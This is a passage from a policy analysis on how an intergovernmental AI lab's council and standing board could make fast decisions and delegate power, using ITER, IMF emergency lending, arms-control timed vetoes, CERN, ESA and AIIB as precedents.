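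The Council also chose reversible measures and left some of the harder questions for later. It barred new collaborations but did not cancel CERN's 2019 cooperation agreement with Russia. At ESA, management dealt with part of the problem itself. After Roscosmos withdrew its staff from Europe's spaceport in French Guiana, which put five launches for European institutions on hold, the director-general began looking for other rockets before bringing proposals to the member states. An AI lab could divide its work in the same way, with management preparing the options and governments deciding whether a partnership should continue.

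Extraordinary sessions also become less practical the more often a council needs them, because delegates who would drop other business for a war are less likely to do so for the fourth disputed test result of the year.

### ITER and the cost of slow decisions

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building it together, and they contribute mostly components. A domestic agency for each member buys its share, while a central organisation sets the specifications and assembles the machine. The founding agreement calls for an outside assessment of the management every two years. William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, led the one in 2013.

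The review by Madia's team was so harsh that the ITER Council restricted who could read it. According to *Science* (2014), the team found that political considerations often swayed votes and that the Council acted only when it was unanimous, with a devastating effect on cost and schedule. By then the expected completion date had slipped from 2016 to 2020 and the estimated cost had tripled to at least €16 billion.

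The *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union* by Fusion for Energy, the EU's domestic agency, gives more of the assessors' findings. They thought consensus among seven parties was unsuitable for a first-of-a-kind project that needed rapid decisions. They also blamed the split between the central organisation and the domestic agencies for the inordinate time that small problems took. Another criticism, which had little to do with speed, was that the Council approved schedules reflecting a political wish to finish by a certain date, with no realistic assessment of whether anyone could do the work by then.

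A typical dispute began when a component's design changed after an agency had ordered the part. Somebody had to pay for the alteration, and the seven parties might not even agree that it was necessary. Robert Iotti, who chaired the Council, told Physics Today that such arguments could drag on for months (*New ITER head is confident the fusion energy project will succeed*, 2015). Bernard Bigot, who became director-general in March 2015, said some had gone on for six years without a resolution (quoted in *Star power*, 2015).

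Infrequent council meetings cannot explain a delay of six years. The ITER Council held its fifteenth meeting in November 2014 and its seventeenth a year later, so at that pace it would have met about a dozen times during such a dispute. The parties had plenty of chances to decide, but no way to do so when one of them disagreed. A standing body with the same seven parties and the same need for consensus might have settled no more, even if it had met every week.

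Calling extraordinary sessions did not make the Council quick either. In November 2013 it accepted the assessors' findings, including that the delays needed immediate attention, as ITER announced at the time. It then asked for an action plan by mid-January and met in extraordinary session on 13 February 2014, about twelve weeks after accepting the findings and slightly longer than the average wait for an ordinary quarterly session. According to ITER (2014), the Council unanimously approved reforms in response to all eleven recommendations. Madia's team had urged the members to act like a board of directors, Iotti said in Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014), and this time they took the advice seriously. Many of the same complaints had appeared in a 2011 review.

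The main remedy came in March 2015, when the Council appointed Bigot and endorsed his action plan at a one-day extraordinary meeting in Paris (ITER, 2015). In an interview published by ITER (2015), Bigot said that the Council had "fully empowered" the director-general to take technical and financial decisions for the whole project. He had made broader authority a condition of accepting the job. The Council also agreed to a reserve fund for design changes, so the director-general would no longer have to ask it for money each time.

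An Executive Project Board would consist of the director-general and the heads of the seven domestic agencies. Bigot says in *Pull together for fusion* that the board brought the managers together at least once a month, in person or by video. If an agency head still disagreed with the director-general about a change, the Council would settle the dispute within a short time limit, though Iotti expected this to be rare.

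The early results were encouraging. In June 2015 Bigot blocked further changes affecting the design of the buildings, and in the second half of the year Fusion for Energy completed the designs for three levels of the main building. The agency judged that the new board was working well. Its own index of completed against planned milestones rose from an average of 63 per cent in 2014 to 78 per cent in 2015, though its new acting director and its own action plan may account for some of that improvement. An official at the US Department of Energy, which pays the American share, liked the new structure in principle but thought it too early to judge.

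ITER's Executive Project Board is made up of managers rather than the governments' delegates to the Council, so it is not a standing body in the sense used here. The member governments dealt with slow decisions by giving management more power, which a standing body is meant to avoid. They could accept this because most of the disputed decisions concerned the design of components and the cost of changing them.

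The Council still had to approve the choice of the two deputy directors-general, and it kept control of the overall schedule. When management presented a new schedule in November 2015, the Council approved only the milestones for 2016 and 2017. It evidently thought the rest could wait seven months, and asked for an independent review of it by June 2016.

### How much of the premise survives

ITER is evidence that slow decisions can do great harm, but only weak evidence that the decisions reserved for governments are the urgent ones. Much of an AI lab's urgent business would probably resemble ITER's, such as repairing a failed cluster, replacing a supplier or changing a test. Governments could leave this work to management within a budget. They could also plan for training runs, set conditions for releases and give standing orders for emergency shutdowns in advance. None of these decisions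 would then be both urgent and reserved for governments.

It holds for a smaller group of decisions that are political, that nobody could have settled in advance, and that lose much of their value within about two weeks. Restarting a dangerous training run may belong here, and so may responding to a theft or to an order like that of June 2026. The only evidence for this group is one episode at a private company and some reasoning about accidents that no joint lab has yet had. Still, a founder who waited for better evidence would have to design the procedure during the first crisis.

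How often such decisions come up matters as much as how urgent they are. If a lab faced one a year, its full council could probably manage with a right to meet at two or three days' notice, or with a silence procedure or a timed veto, neither of which requires a meeting. If it faced one a month, ministers would soon send their deputies instead, and the lab would have a standing body whether or not its founders had planned for one.

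## Procedures for deciding quickly between sessions

Before a standing body can decide something between sessions, staff have to write the papers, governments have to read them and settle a position, and the body's members have to convene and vote. Procedures meant to speed up decisions usually shorten only one or two of these steps, so whether the body can act in time depends on which step was slow.

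### Boards that are always in session

The IMF's Executive Board sits in continuous session, which has almost eliminated the wait for a meeting. The Fund's founders also considered a plan by Keynes under which, according to an IMF staff paper (2009), only finance ministers and central bank governors could have served as directors. People of that rank could not live in Washington, so management and staff would have handled the daily business. Harry Dexter White's rival plan for a resident board prevailed, partly because members wanted political control over operations as well as long-term strategy. Resident directors are always available, but they have less authority than ministers and have to consult their governments more often.

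A board in continuous session can still decide slowly if papers must circulate well before each meeting. The IMF's *Asian Flu*, a chapter of its official history, reports that in 1997 directors normally received the papers on a loan at least three weeks before the meeting and used the time to consult their capitals. By 2020 the normal period was two weeks, according to the IMF's *Streamlining Procedures for Board Consideration of the Fund's Emergency Financing* (2020). If a board meets three times a week and papers are due 14 days ahead, an item waits about 15 days on average, including about one day for the next meeting. If the board met weekly, the average would be about 17 and a half days. A joint AI lab that paid for resident representatives so its board could meet three times a week, but kept the two-week rule, would therefore decide about two days sooner than if its board met weekly.

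### Silence procedures and "lapse of time"

A silence procedure lets members decide without meeting. The chair or the secretariat circulates a text with a deadline, and the text takes effect unless a member objects in time. NATO and the European Union both use such procedures, and the IMF's version is a decision by "lapse of time". In a typical example, the IMF's Secretary circulated the *Proposal to Hold Particular Meetings of the Executive Board*, which concerned online meetings, on Tuesday 28 June 2022. It would count as approved at 5:30 p.m. on Thursday unless a director asked for a meeting.

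A silence procedure is a way to adopt a text after it has been negotiated. Directors had five days to object to the IMF's *Board Meeting Operations Under the New Ways of Working* (2022), but a committee had already endorsed the report and staff had revised it to reflect the committee members' comments. Without that preparation, the first objection forces everyone to start over.

The effect of an objection matters more than the length of the deadline. In a body that works by consensus, such as NATO's council, one objection stops the text until somebody satisfies the objector. At the IMF, an objection only moves the item to a meeting, where the usual majority decides. When the IMF uses lapse of time for its regular reviews of members' economies, any director can object up to two business days before the period ends. The director need not announce the reasons but should explain them to the colleague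 who represents the country under review. One member can therefore insist on a discussion but cannot prevent a decision, and a joint lab would do well to copy this rule.

Silence procedures work better in small bodies. If each of *n* members independently objects with probability *q*, a text passes with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at 5 per cent, a board of 8 would adopt about two texts in three, and a council of 30 only about one in five. Governments talk to each other, so real objections tend to cluster and the difference is probably smaller. Still, a procedure that suits a lab with eight founding members may stop working after the lab has admitted twenty more.

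Large councils use silence procedures too. In March 2020, when delegates could not safely meet in New York, the UN General Assembly allowed its president to circulate draft decisions to all 193 members and give them at least 72 hours to object. IMF governors can also vote without meeting, which is useful because their annual session lasts only a few hours (Lamdany and Martinez-Diaz 2009, *Studies of IMF Governance*), but a governor has to send in a vote for it to count. The governors received the IMF's *Official Business of the Fund* (2021), a resolution on audits, budgets and similar matters, on 20 September, and the Secretary reported the result on 8 October. This routine business took 18 days when members had to answer, whereas the Board's two lapse-of-time decisions took two and five days.

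Most of what organisations decide by silence is minor. The IMF archives list 16,729 items under "Lapse of time approval", though one decision may account for several items. They include papers on directors' travel and on entertainment expenses at the 1988 annual meeting. Limiting the procedure to minor matters makes sense because silence can mean that a government agrees, that it does not care, or that the responsible official was away and did not read the text. This ambiguity matters little when the subject is travel, but if a lab released a dangerous model after eight governments had failed to answer an email, it could hardly claim that they had approved. Deciding by silence also makes it easy for members to approve whatever staff propose without scrutiny, a problem discussed in a later section.

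### The IMF's emergency track

After a financial crisis in Mexico, the IMF's directors agreed in September 1995 on a faster way to handle urgent loans. They called it a mechanism, although, as their chairman remarked, it was really a procedure and involved no new money. The IMF's *Emergency Financing Mechanism* (1995) describes these steps:

1. Management judges, in consultation with the Board, that a member faces a truly exceptional threat to its financial stability. It tells the Board at once that it intends to use the procedure, and gives a likely timetable.
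2. Staff circulate a short report on the member's economy as soon as they can.
3. While staff negotiate with the member, management briefs the Board regularly on the likely size and terms of the loan, so that directors can give guidance. If other lenders' money will matter, consultations with them begin at the outset.
4. Once staff and the member agree on a programme, staff aim to circulate the documents within about five days.
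5. The Board is ready to decide 48 to 72 hours later.
6. After approval, the Board continues to follow the case and normally carries out a full review within one or two months.

Only the fifth step shortens the Board's reading time. The procedure makes up for that by involving directors earlier, before the terms are settled. By the time the final papers arrive, a director who has attended the briefings should know most of their contents and should already have consulted officials in the capital.

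Some directors objected that there were no objective criteria for an emergency. Others replied that it would be hard to define one in advance, and the Board left it to management's initial judgement. This created a risk that members would ask for the fast track whenever they were in a hurry, but they don't seem to have done so. The IMF listed only 13 countries for which it had used the mechanism between 1995 and early 2020. Having to negotiate quickly and, normally, carry out some reforms before the Board voted may have discouraged casual requests.

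### Korea, December 1997

South Korea's 1997 crisis was one of the procedure's hardest tests. The country's banks owed large short-term debts in foreign currency, and foreign lenders were refusing to renew them. The government announced on 21 November that it would seek an IMF loan, and the Board heard a first report the same day. When IMF negotiators reached Seoul on 26 November, they found that no more than $9 billion of the country's $24 billion in official reserves was usable. The IMF had tentatively scheduled a Board meeting for 18 December, by which time the usable reserves would probably have run out.

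The negotiators sent a first draft to Washington on 29 November, but senior staff rejected it as too weak. On 3 December the negotiators reached agreement with the Korean government, then stayed up all night to write the report and faxed it to headquarters. The 14-hour time difference helped it reach directors the same day. The Managing Director briefed them by video link from Tokyo, the first time the Board had met that way. On 4 December the Board approved a loan of about $21 billion, the largest in the Fund's history, of which Korea could draw about $5.6 billion immediately. The IMF announced the terms that evening (IMF 1997).

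The process took 13 days from the public request, and the Board had the papers for about one day, less than even the emergency procedure allowed. The normal three weeks would have been too long. Korea was losing $700 million of reserves a day, and at that rate $9 billion of reserves would last about 13 days, whereas three weeks from 3 December would have ended on 24 December.

The decision was poor, or at least inadequate. Directors approved the programme despite nearly universal scepticism. To make the figures balance, staff had assumed that foreign banks would renew 90 per cent of the debts falling due. Only about 30 per cent were being renewed, and the team knew the assumption was unrealistic. In the two weeks after approval, the Korean won fell 45 per cent against the dollar. The IMF's evaluators later found that the early December measures had failed to restore confidence. On 24 December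 the Fund announced a stronger programme and a coordinated arrangement for foreign banks to renew their loans.

Haste explains only part of the failure. Senior finance officials from the seven largest Western economies had met at a New York airport on 26 November and declined to press private banks jointly to keep lending. More reading time for the Board would not have changed their minds. The Board limited the damage by releasing the money in stages. It reviewed the programme after two weeks, well ahead of the one or two months in the 1995 procedure, and could adjust the next payment. A body that has to decide on weak evidence can at least make its first decision small and set a date for the second. A lab's board could do the same by letting a few hundred outside testers use a model for two weeks before anyone else gets access.

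### Emergency lending in the pandemic

Covid-19 posed a different problem because the requests came all at once. In April 2020 the IMF expected around 80 countries to ask for help. Payments under its existing emergency loans had come three to four months after a shock on average, and the quickest on record, to Mozambique in 2019, had taken more than three weeks.

IMF staff proposed that the Board consider requests four business days after receiving the papers, with at least six business days' notice of the date. They shortened the papers, wrote templates for the standard parts and cut management's review of the initial policy notes from three days to 12 hours. The Board activated the procedure on 6 April for three months and renewed it in July. The text as amended that month allowed five business days (IMF decisions, 2020).

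Between March 2020 and the end of 2021 the Fund approved 88 requests for emergency financing, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Provision of Fund Financing*. Counting other kinds of loan as well, a record 62 countries received support in the first three months. An emergency request typically took three to four weeks, though South Africa's took 12 because the government wanted to build political consensus at home and had to negotiate its budget commitments. The Board's four or five days were a small part of the total. Staff and the borrowing government needed most of the time for their own work, which no voting rule could have shortened.

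Approvals were faster partly because less was required of countries. Before the pandemic, countries had to take specific measures before the Board voted on about 30 per cent of emergency requests. That share fell to 5 per cent for pandemic requests approved before June 2020. It rose to 25 per cent from June onwards, but by then most of the emergency requests had gone through. Staff also gave countries the benefit of the doubt in some difficult judgements about whether they could carry their debts. Directors grew worried that governments might misuse the money, and staff discussed safeguards with them in late May, but the Board did not endorse formal guidance until October.

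The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF's Emergency Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2023) is largely positive. It credits the emergency loans with softening the fall in output and does not second-guess decisions that had to be made quickly. But it finds that staff did only limited analysis of the risks to the Fund in the first months, and that the quality of the Fund's loans deteriorated significantly. It also reports that many members felt poorly consulted at the start, even though management had held three informal briefings for the Board in March. A few countries seem to have waited longer or received less because of uneven treatment, and the report attributes some of the variation to political considerations among the largest shareholders.

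The Board could follow the single negotiation with Korea closely. Nobody could have followed dozens that closely in the spring of 2020, so the Fund dropped conditions and relied on checking afterwards how countries had spent the money. That was defensible for loans, because countries will repay most of them. An AI lab that put every model update through its emergency track would face the same pressure to check less beforehand, with less chance of correcting mistakes later.

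### Timed vetoes in two arms-control treaties

Under a timed veto, an action goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it before a deadline, whereas emergency tracks still require a vote in favour. The best-known timed veto is in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member state that suspects another of breaking the convention can request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to any site in that country. The 41-member Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which requires the votes of three-quarters of all its members. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention.

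Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, an inspection at the site of a suspected nuclear explosion would go ahead only if at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members voted for it. The Council would have 96 hours to decide on a request.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 41 | 51 |
| Time for a decision | 12 hours | 96 hours |
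| Result if nobody votes | Inspection goes ahead | No inspection |
| Votes needed for the other result | 31 against | 30 in favour |
| Smallest group that can secure the default | 11 that do not oppose | 22 that do not support |

The two governments directly involved may not take part in a vote to stop a chemical weapons inspection, but stopping it still requires three-quarters of the Council's full membership. If both governments sit on the Council, the inspection goes ahead as long as at least nine of the other 39 members do not vote to stop it.

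The difference between these rules is clearest when members have no instructions. Suppose that half of each council hears nothing from home before the deadline and does not vote. The chemical weapons inspection then goes ahead even if every vote cast is against it, while the nuclear inspection fails even if every vote cast is for it. When so many governments do not vote, the treaty's drafters have in effect made the decision. Shorter deadlines will make this happen more often.

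The test-ban treaty also changes the default partway through an inspection. Once the Council has approved an inspection, the team reports within 25 days, and the work continues unless a majority of all members votes within 72 hours to end it. Drilling for samples, which is more intrusive, again needs a majority in favour.

These rules show what governments were willing to sign, but not how well the procedures work. No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, so nobody knows whether 41 delegations can make a considered judgement in 12 hours. The test-ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 but is not in force, because all 44 states listed in it must ratify it first and several, including China and the United States, have not. The lack of inspection requests also suggests that an easy procedure is not enough if starting it means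 publicly accusing another government. A joint lab should probably let its head of safety start the procedure as well as its members, who may be reluctant to embarrass a partner.

### What silence should mean

Some members will miss a short deadline, so the founders of a lab have to decide what happens when they do. The choice depends on which mistake would be worse. Let *p* be the probability that an action is right, *D* the loss if the lab fails to take it when it should, and *H* the loss if the lab takes it when it shouldn't. Going ahead is the better default if *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means that

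*p* > *H*/(*D* + *H*)

Suppose that leaving a dangerous model running would do 20 times as much harm as shutting down a safe one. Then *H* is 1 and *D* is 20, and the shutdown should go ahead if the chance that it is right is more than about 5 per cent. For publishing a model's weights, the numbers might be reversed, with *H* at 20 and *D* at 1, and the lab should publish only if it is more than 95 per cent sure. These figures are invented, and real governments would disagree about them. But governments can often agree on which loss is much larger, even if not on its size, and they need little more than that to choose a default.

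Being able to undo an action limits *H*. If the lab shuts down a model by mistake, the loss stops growing when it switches the model back on. Published weights cannot be recalled, so the loss from publishing them by mistake has no such limit. Silence should therefore count as consent when delay is the larger danger, and as refusal when the action is irreversible.

#### Shutting a model down

Suppose a lab has an eight-member board and a model that customers use over the internet. On a Friday evening, the head of safety finds signs that the model is helping someone plan a serious attack, and asks for a shutdown. Under a rule like that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the shutdown would begin after 12 hours unless six of the eight members voted against it. If three governments could not be reached, the other five could not stop it. With a rule that required six votes in favour, the same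 three absences would keep the model running all weekend. If 12 hours is too long to wait, management can switch the model off first under standing orders and start the board's 12 hours afterwards.

A serious drawback of this rule is that any three members could shut the model down by refusing to object, perhaps because it competes with a company in their own country. The remedy is to make a shutdown easy to start but hard to prolong. The board might have to meet within a week, with five votes enough to restart the model. A ban on repeated requests based on the same facts would stop the three from shutting it down again the next day. Restarting should still need votes in favour, because if a shutdown expired automatically, a possibly dangerous model would return to service without a vote.

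The case for consent by silence also weakens as more people depend on the model. Turning off a system that hospitals use to read scans may injure patients, so the loss from a mistaken shutdown is no longer small. A lab might keep a restricted version running for such users, or tell them before they sign up that the service can stop without notice.

#### Releasing a model

The default for a release should be refusal. Publishing the weights might require six votes out of eight by the deadline, with an absent member counting as a vote against. Three governments that have not finished reading the test results can then delay publication by not voting. This will annoy the staff and may reduce the lab's lead, but the lab can still publish the weights next month.

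Access over the internet falls in between, since the lab can withdraw it but cannot take back the knowledge or software that users have already obtained. Five votes might be enough, especially for a limited release with a review after two weeks. If three governments were absent, the other five could unanimously open the model to testers, but they could not publish its weights.

When silence counts as consent, the wording of a question can defeat a carefully chosen default. "Shall the lab stop the training run?" and "Shall the lab continue the training run?" concern the same decision, but silence stops the run under the first wording and continues it under the second. Whoever drafts the proposal could choose the wording that favours the result they want, or send it out just before a holiday. The rules should therefore specify the outcome that follows from silence, such as "the model stays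 off", rather than only that silence approves the proposal.

### Instructions from capitals

Delegates have to know what their governments want even when the deadline is short. The IMF's three-week period for papers existed so that directors could find this out. According to the IMF, its directors' independence from their governments varies greatly between seats and over time, so only some can vote on their own judgement when there is no time to ask.

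In the Korean case, the largest lenders had been working on the question for more than a week before the Board voted on 4 December. Their finance officials had discussed the loan at the airport on 26 November. An American Treasury official had moved into the negotiators' hotel in Seoul, and the IMF's history concludes that its mission chief was in effect negotiating with both governments. On 30 November the main creditors' directors apparently said that their support would depend on the strength of the programme. Smaller members had the Board's briefings and roughly one day with the papers. Early warning can therefore replace a long reading period only for the governments that are warned.

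A government can also give its delegate standing instructions on how to vote if certain events occur. It might tell its delegate at a joint lab to support any shutdown that the head of safety requests, oppose any publication of weights without a completed security test, and telephone a named official about everything else. The delegate could then vote within minutes on a case that the instructions cover, because the ministries would have debated the position months earlier, without time pressure.

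Standing instructions to delegates do not require governments to agree on a common rule. If governments can describe a situation well enough to instruct their delegates, and all agree on the response, they could write a rule for management to apply and would not need a board. But one government may tolerate more risk than another. Each can change its instructions on any day without reopening a text that all eight have approved, and can keep them secret, which is useful if they concern the theft of a model by a foreign state. The vote then combines eight different positions that the governments have not reconciled.

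Standing instructions fail when an event matches none of the situations they describe. In 1995 the IMF's directors could not agree on how to define a financial emergency in advance, even though they were much more familiar with financial crises than anyone is with accidents involving advanced AI. Standing instructions are also of little help in bargaining. If another member offers to support a restart in return for new safeguards, a delegate with orders to vote for or against the original proposal has no instructions for responding to the offer.

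In such cases, a government can limit its delegate's discretion according to the consequences of a measure instead of the event that prompts it. The delegate might have authority to agree to any measure that the lab can reverse within two weeks, whatever the reason for it, but have to consult the capital about anything else. This would cover most interim steps, such as keeping a model offline or suspending a partner's access, and would give ministries time to study what had happened. It would not cover a release of weights or a public accusation of theft, so the board should wait until delegates have consulted their capitals before doing either.

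The authority is of little use unless people have practised using it. Each member government would need an on-call official with the security clearance to read the lab's reports, a deputy for nights and holidays, and regular briefings so that both already know about the model when a crisis begins. After the pandemic, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office suggested table-top exercises to prepare for the next global crisis. A lab could run one before its first large training run, with a real 12-hour deadline, and count how many of its member governments answered.

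With these arrangements, a standing body could probably make a considered decision within several days, as the IMF's Board has done, if staff had warned the capitals when the problem first appeared. Within hours, its members could only apply instructions they already had or let the default take effect, so the governments would have made the important choices before the crisis began.

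## How a council delegates a power and keeps a hold on it

The third premise is that a council can delegate a decision and still keep control of it. If it cannot do both, the standing body's speed is of little use. Several organisations have tried, and their rules differ in how much power they hand over and what the higher body can do afterwards.

### Degrees of delegation

A lower body can have four degrees of authority. They differ most clearly in what happens if the higher body does nothing.

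| Degree | What the lower body does | If the higher body does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Gives an opinion | There is no decision | CERN's Scientific Policy Committee |
| Prepare | Negotiates a text | There is no decision | Coreper, on EU legislation |
| Decide subject to call-in | Takes a decision that others can take back before it has effect | The decision takes effect after a waiting period | The president of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, on many loans |
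| Decide finally | Takes a decision with immediate effect | The decision stands | CERN's Finance Committee, on contracts |

A body that prepares decisions has much more influence than one that only advises. After hearing an opinion, governments still have to negotiate with each other, but a prepared text already contains their bargain, and a minister who reopens one clause may lose a concession in another.

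When a council delegates a final decision, it gives up the chance to stop that decision beforehand. It can usually still withdraw the authority for future cases, and it may be able to reverse the decision afterwards.

One body can have different degrees of authority over different matters. A joint AI lab's board might have the final say on keeping a model offline. It might also be able to restart the model, unless the council calls in that decision, but only prepare the decision to publish the model's weights for the council to make.

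### Limits set in advance

The strongest limit is a treaty list of powers that the council may not delegate. The list binds the council itself, so a majority cannot delegate those powers for convenience. National law may add limits, as Germany's Constitutional Court did in a ruling on a small parliamentary committee.

Because treaties take years to amend, a treaty list of decisions reserved to the council works for matters that change little, such as the admission of members, but works badly for technical matters. If a founding treaty reserved every training run above a fixed amount of computing, within a few years the list might cover nearly everything the lab did.

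A money ceiling is easier to adjust and easy to apply, but cost is a poor measure of danger. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), a development bank in Beijing, has a ceiling of $300 million for a government-backed project. The campaign group CENFA considers this figure meaningless as a guide to the harm a project could do to local people and the environment. The problem would be worse at an AI lab, where publishing a model's weights costs almost nothing.

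If a delegation has an expiry date, the members who want to keep it need the votes to renew it. Otherwise it continues until the members who want to take the power back win a majority or a consensus. In a council that works by consensus, a single state can therefore block the renewal of a delegation that expires, or the withdrawal of one that does not. The IMF's faster pandemic lending procedure, for example, would have lapsed after three months if the directors had not renewed it. A lab should set expiry dates that fall shortly after an ordinary council session, so that an authority does not run out in the middle of an emergency.

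A duty to report gives the council the information it needs to use its other powers, provided that the reports arrive on time. *Independent Review of the Delegated Project Approval Process* (De Silva, 2024) found that the AIIB's staff had failed to tell the directors promptly about six of the 11 projects that the president approved under delegated authority in 2021 and 2022. The lapses seem to have been clerical, and they stopped after the bank changed its information system.

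### Approval after the fact

Under a ratification rule, the lower body acts at once and the council confirms or rejects the action later. This works well when a rejection can undo most of the action's effects. For example, if a lab's board suspends a partner's access to a model and the council disagrees three weeks later, the lab can restore the access.

If the board has published the model's weights, the council can reject the decision and replace the people who took it, but the weights will stay public.

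The council is also likely to vote differently once the weights have been published, because it can no longer choose to keep them private. It can only endorse or disown the publication, and disowning it embarrasses the lab, may help anyone who wants to sue, and does not make the weights private again. A sensible delegate might therefore ratify a publication that he or she would have opposed a month earlier, which gives a board that expects this a reason to publish before the council votes.

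Fear of dismissal restrains staff to some extent. It is a weaker restraint on a government representative who voted as their government wished, because only that government can recall them.

Even reversible actions become harder to undo with time. If a lab shuts researchers out for a week, they will come back, but after a year many will have found other jobs. The deadline for ratification should therefore fall before the action becomes hard to reverse. If the action is irreversible from the start, the council needs to approve it beforehand or accept that it has delegated the decision for good.

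### The IMF's reserved powers

The IMF's founders listed in Article XII the powers that the governors could not delegate. In the original text, as published by the United Nations, the list begins with admitting new members and setting the conditions of their admission, and also includes revising quotas, expelling a member and liquidating the Fund.

An amendment that came into force in 1978 replaced the list with a general formula, which still stands in the IMF's *Articles of Agreement* (2020). The governors may delegate any power except those that the Articles confer on them directly. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, the Articles give the governors some powers explicitly and a much larger number only by implication. The governors can delegate only the implied powers, and in their by-laws they have delegated all of them to the Executive Board.

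The division between the two groups therefore depends on drafting. A power stays with the governors if the Articles name them in connection with it, and any matter the drafters did not think of goes to the board.

The urgent decisions that a standing body exists to take are mostly ones nobody foresaw. The board would have no authority over them if the council kept everything it had not expressly delegated, as founders who care about control will be tempted to insist. A joint lab could divide the unforeseen cases by reversibility, as a government might in its delegate's instructions, with the board deciding on measures that the lab can soon undo and the council on the rest.

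Even when a power is reserved to the governors, the board may work out the decision. In late 2023 the IMF's Executive Board drew up a 50 per cent increase in quotas, and about six weeks later the governors approved it by a vote without meeting. Quotas largely determine votes, so the governments must have cared about the result, and they had negotiated it through their directors.

### Control through the budget at ESA and CERN

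The Council of the European Space Agency (ESA) sets the level of resources for the agency's science programme for five years at a time, by a unanimous vote of all member states, and adopts each annual budget. ESA's convention requires the Council to set up a Science Programme Committee and authorise it to take the other decisions about the programme, including the choice of missions.

This is a large delegation, since the committee decides what the agency's scientists will spend decades on. The Council can accept it because the total budget is fixed. A state that fears an expensive mission can hold down the budget without following the committee's scientific arguments, and the unanimity rule lets it do so alone.

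The committee's decisions, however, last longer than the Council's budgets. In January 2024 the committee approved the construction of LISA, a set of three spacecraft that will measure gravitational waves, with a launch planned for 2035. The Council sets a new five-year level of resources towards the end of the third year of each period, so it will set several more before the launch. It can still cut the programme's funding, but it would then have to delay or cancel missions on which industry and universities had already started work.

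CERN's Finance Committee, on which every member state sits, approves contracts above set values. The general threshold has long been 750,000 Swiss francs, and management decides on smaller purchases. The committee also examines the director-general's budget proposal, but it only reports to the Council, which decides.

A threshold of 750,000 francs is low for a laboratory that spends more than a billion francs a year, so the committee has many contracts to approve. Member states accept the work partly because they want their own companies to win a fair share. CERN's purchasing rules favour bidders from states that have received few contracts relative to their contributions, within limits on price. The committee therefore checks how the money is distributed as well as whether the purchase makes sense.

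The Council itself decides whether a project goes ahead, before the Finance Committee sees the main contracts. In June 2016 it approved an upgrade of the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's biggest accelerator, with a materials budget of about 950 million francs. A Finance Committee delegate who later voted for a magnet contract was carrying out that decision and did not need to reconsider whether the upgrade was worthwhile.

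A joint AI lab could copy either arrangement. Under ESA's, the council would fix a computing budget and a committee would choose the training runs. This is convenient for research, but the budget would limit how much computing the lab uses, not what it builds, and a small run might produce a more dangerous model than a large one. That weakness matters less in space science. Under CERN's arrangement, the council would approve each major project first, which is slower but gives it more control over what the lab builds.

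### The AIIB's call-in right

The AIIB had 111 approved members in January 2026, according to AIIB (2026). Its governors delegate part of their authority to 12 directors, who live in their own countries and hold regular meetings every quarter. The directors in turn delegate the approval of many projects to the bank's president. A joint lab's governments would want to avoid passing reserved decisions to management in this way, but the same mechanism would work equally well between a council and its standing body. Few organisations have published as much as the AIIB about how their delegation performs.

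The bank's Articles let the directors delegate project approval by a vote of three-quarters of the total voting power. They did so in 2018 by adopting the Accountability Framework, which took effect in January 2019. The president may approve any project unless it falls under an exception. De Silva describes the exceptions and how the directors loosened them in 2023.

| The directors decide if … | From January 2019 | From April 2023 |
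|---|---|---|
| Government-backed financing exceeds | $200 million, later $300 million | $300 million |
| Other loans or guarantees exceed | $100 million, later $150 million | $150 million |
| An equity investment exceeds | $35 million | $35 million |
| The capital that the bank must set aside against losses exceeds | $25 million | $37.5 million |
| The project sets a precedent, such as | The first in a given sector in each member | The first three under a sector strategy |
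| Another development bank leads the project | The usual exceptions apply | AIIB's share exceeds $500 million |

The directors also keep the decision on projects that are outside the bank's region, depart from one of its policies, or raise certain issues between countries, such as the use of a shared river. A project under the ceilings may therefore still need their approval. AIIB's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) record that the directors approved a package for a Chinese leasing company in December 2025, although the bank's own part of the loan was at most $125 million. It presumably came to them under some other exception or through a call-in.

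The directors receive a summary of each project before the president approves it. Any director can call the project in, without giving a reason, from the time it first appears on the list of planned projects until 14 calendar days after the final summary arrives. A project that is called in goes to the board for a decision under the ordinary procedure, so one director cannot stop it alone.

The president's share of approvals grew slowly from 11 per cent in 2019 to 17 per cent in 2022, with a dip during the pandemic, then jumped to 38 per cent in 2023, or 19 projects out of 50. According to the bank's later filings with American regulators, the president had approved 36 of 252 financings by the end of 2023 (AIIB) and 46 of 276 by the end of July 2024 (AIIB). That makes an estimated 10 of the 24 in between, or 42 per cent. By value the share was about a third. The bank had expected the president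 to make half of its approvals by 2025.

Most of the jump came from the last row of the table, the new rule on projects led by another development bank. Without that rule, eight of the president's 19 projects in 2023 would have gone to the directors, and the president's share would have been 22 per cent. Seven of the eight exceeded the limit on capital. The rationale was that the other bank's board had already examined the project, and that most of the same governments sit on that board. But the rule overrides every other exception, including those for precedents. The president used it to approve a road project in Côte d'Ivoire and a port terminal in Egypt, both outside the bank's region. A lab could make the same mistake by exempting any model that a member's national safety institute had already tested.

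Someone also has to decide whether an exception applies. De Silva found four projects affecting international waterways that went to the president because staff thought the effect on neighbouring countries was too small to count. The staff may well have been right, but this meant management judged whether it was allowed to decide. In a lab, the council's own lawyer could sort the cases and refer doubtful ones upward.

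#### How directors used it

Directors called in eight projects between 2019 and the end of 2023, roughly one in five of those on the president's track. A director withdrew one request, the partner bank dropped another project, and the other six reached the board. These included a gas network in India, a solar plant whose suppliers' labour standards worried some directors, and four loans to the Philippines and Indonesia worth $1.6 billion in total. De Silva records no case of the board then refusing a project.

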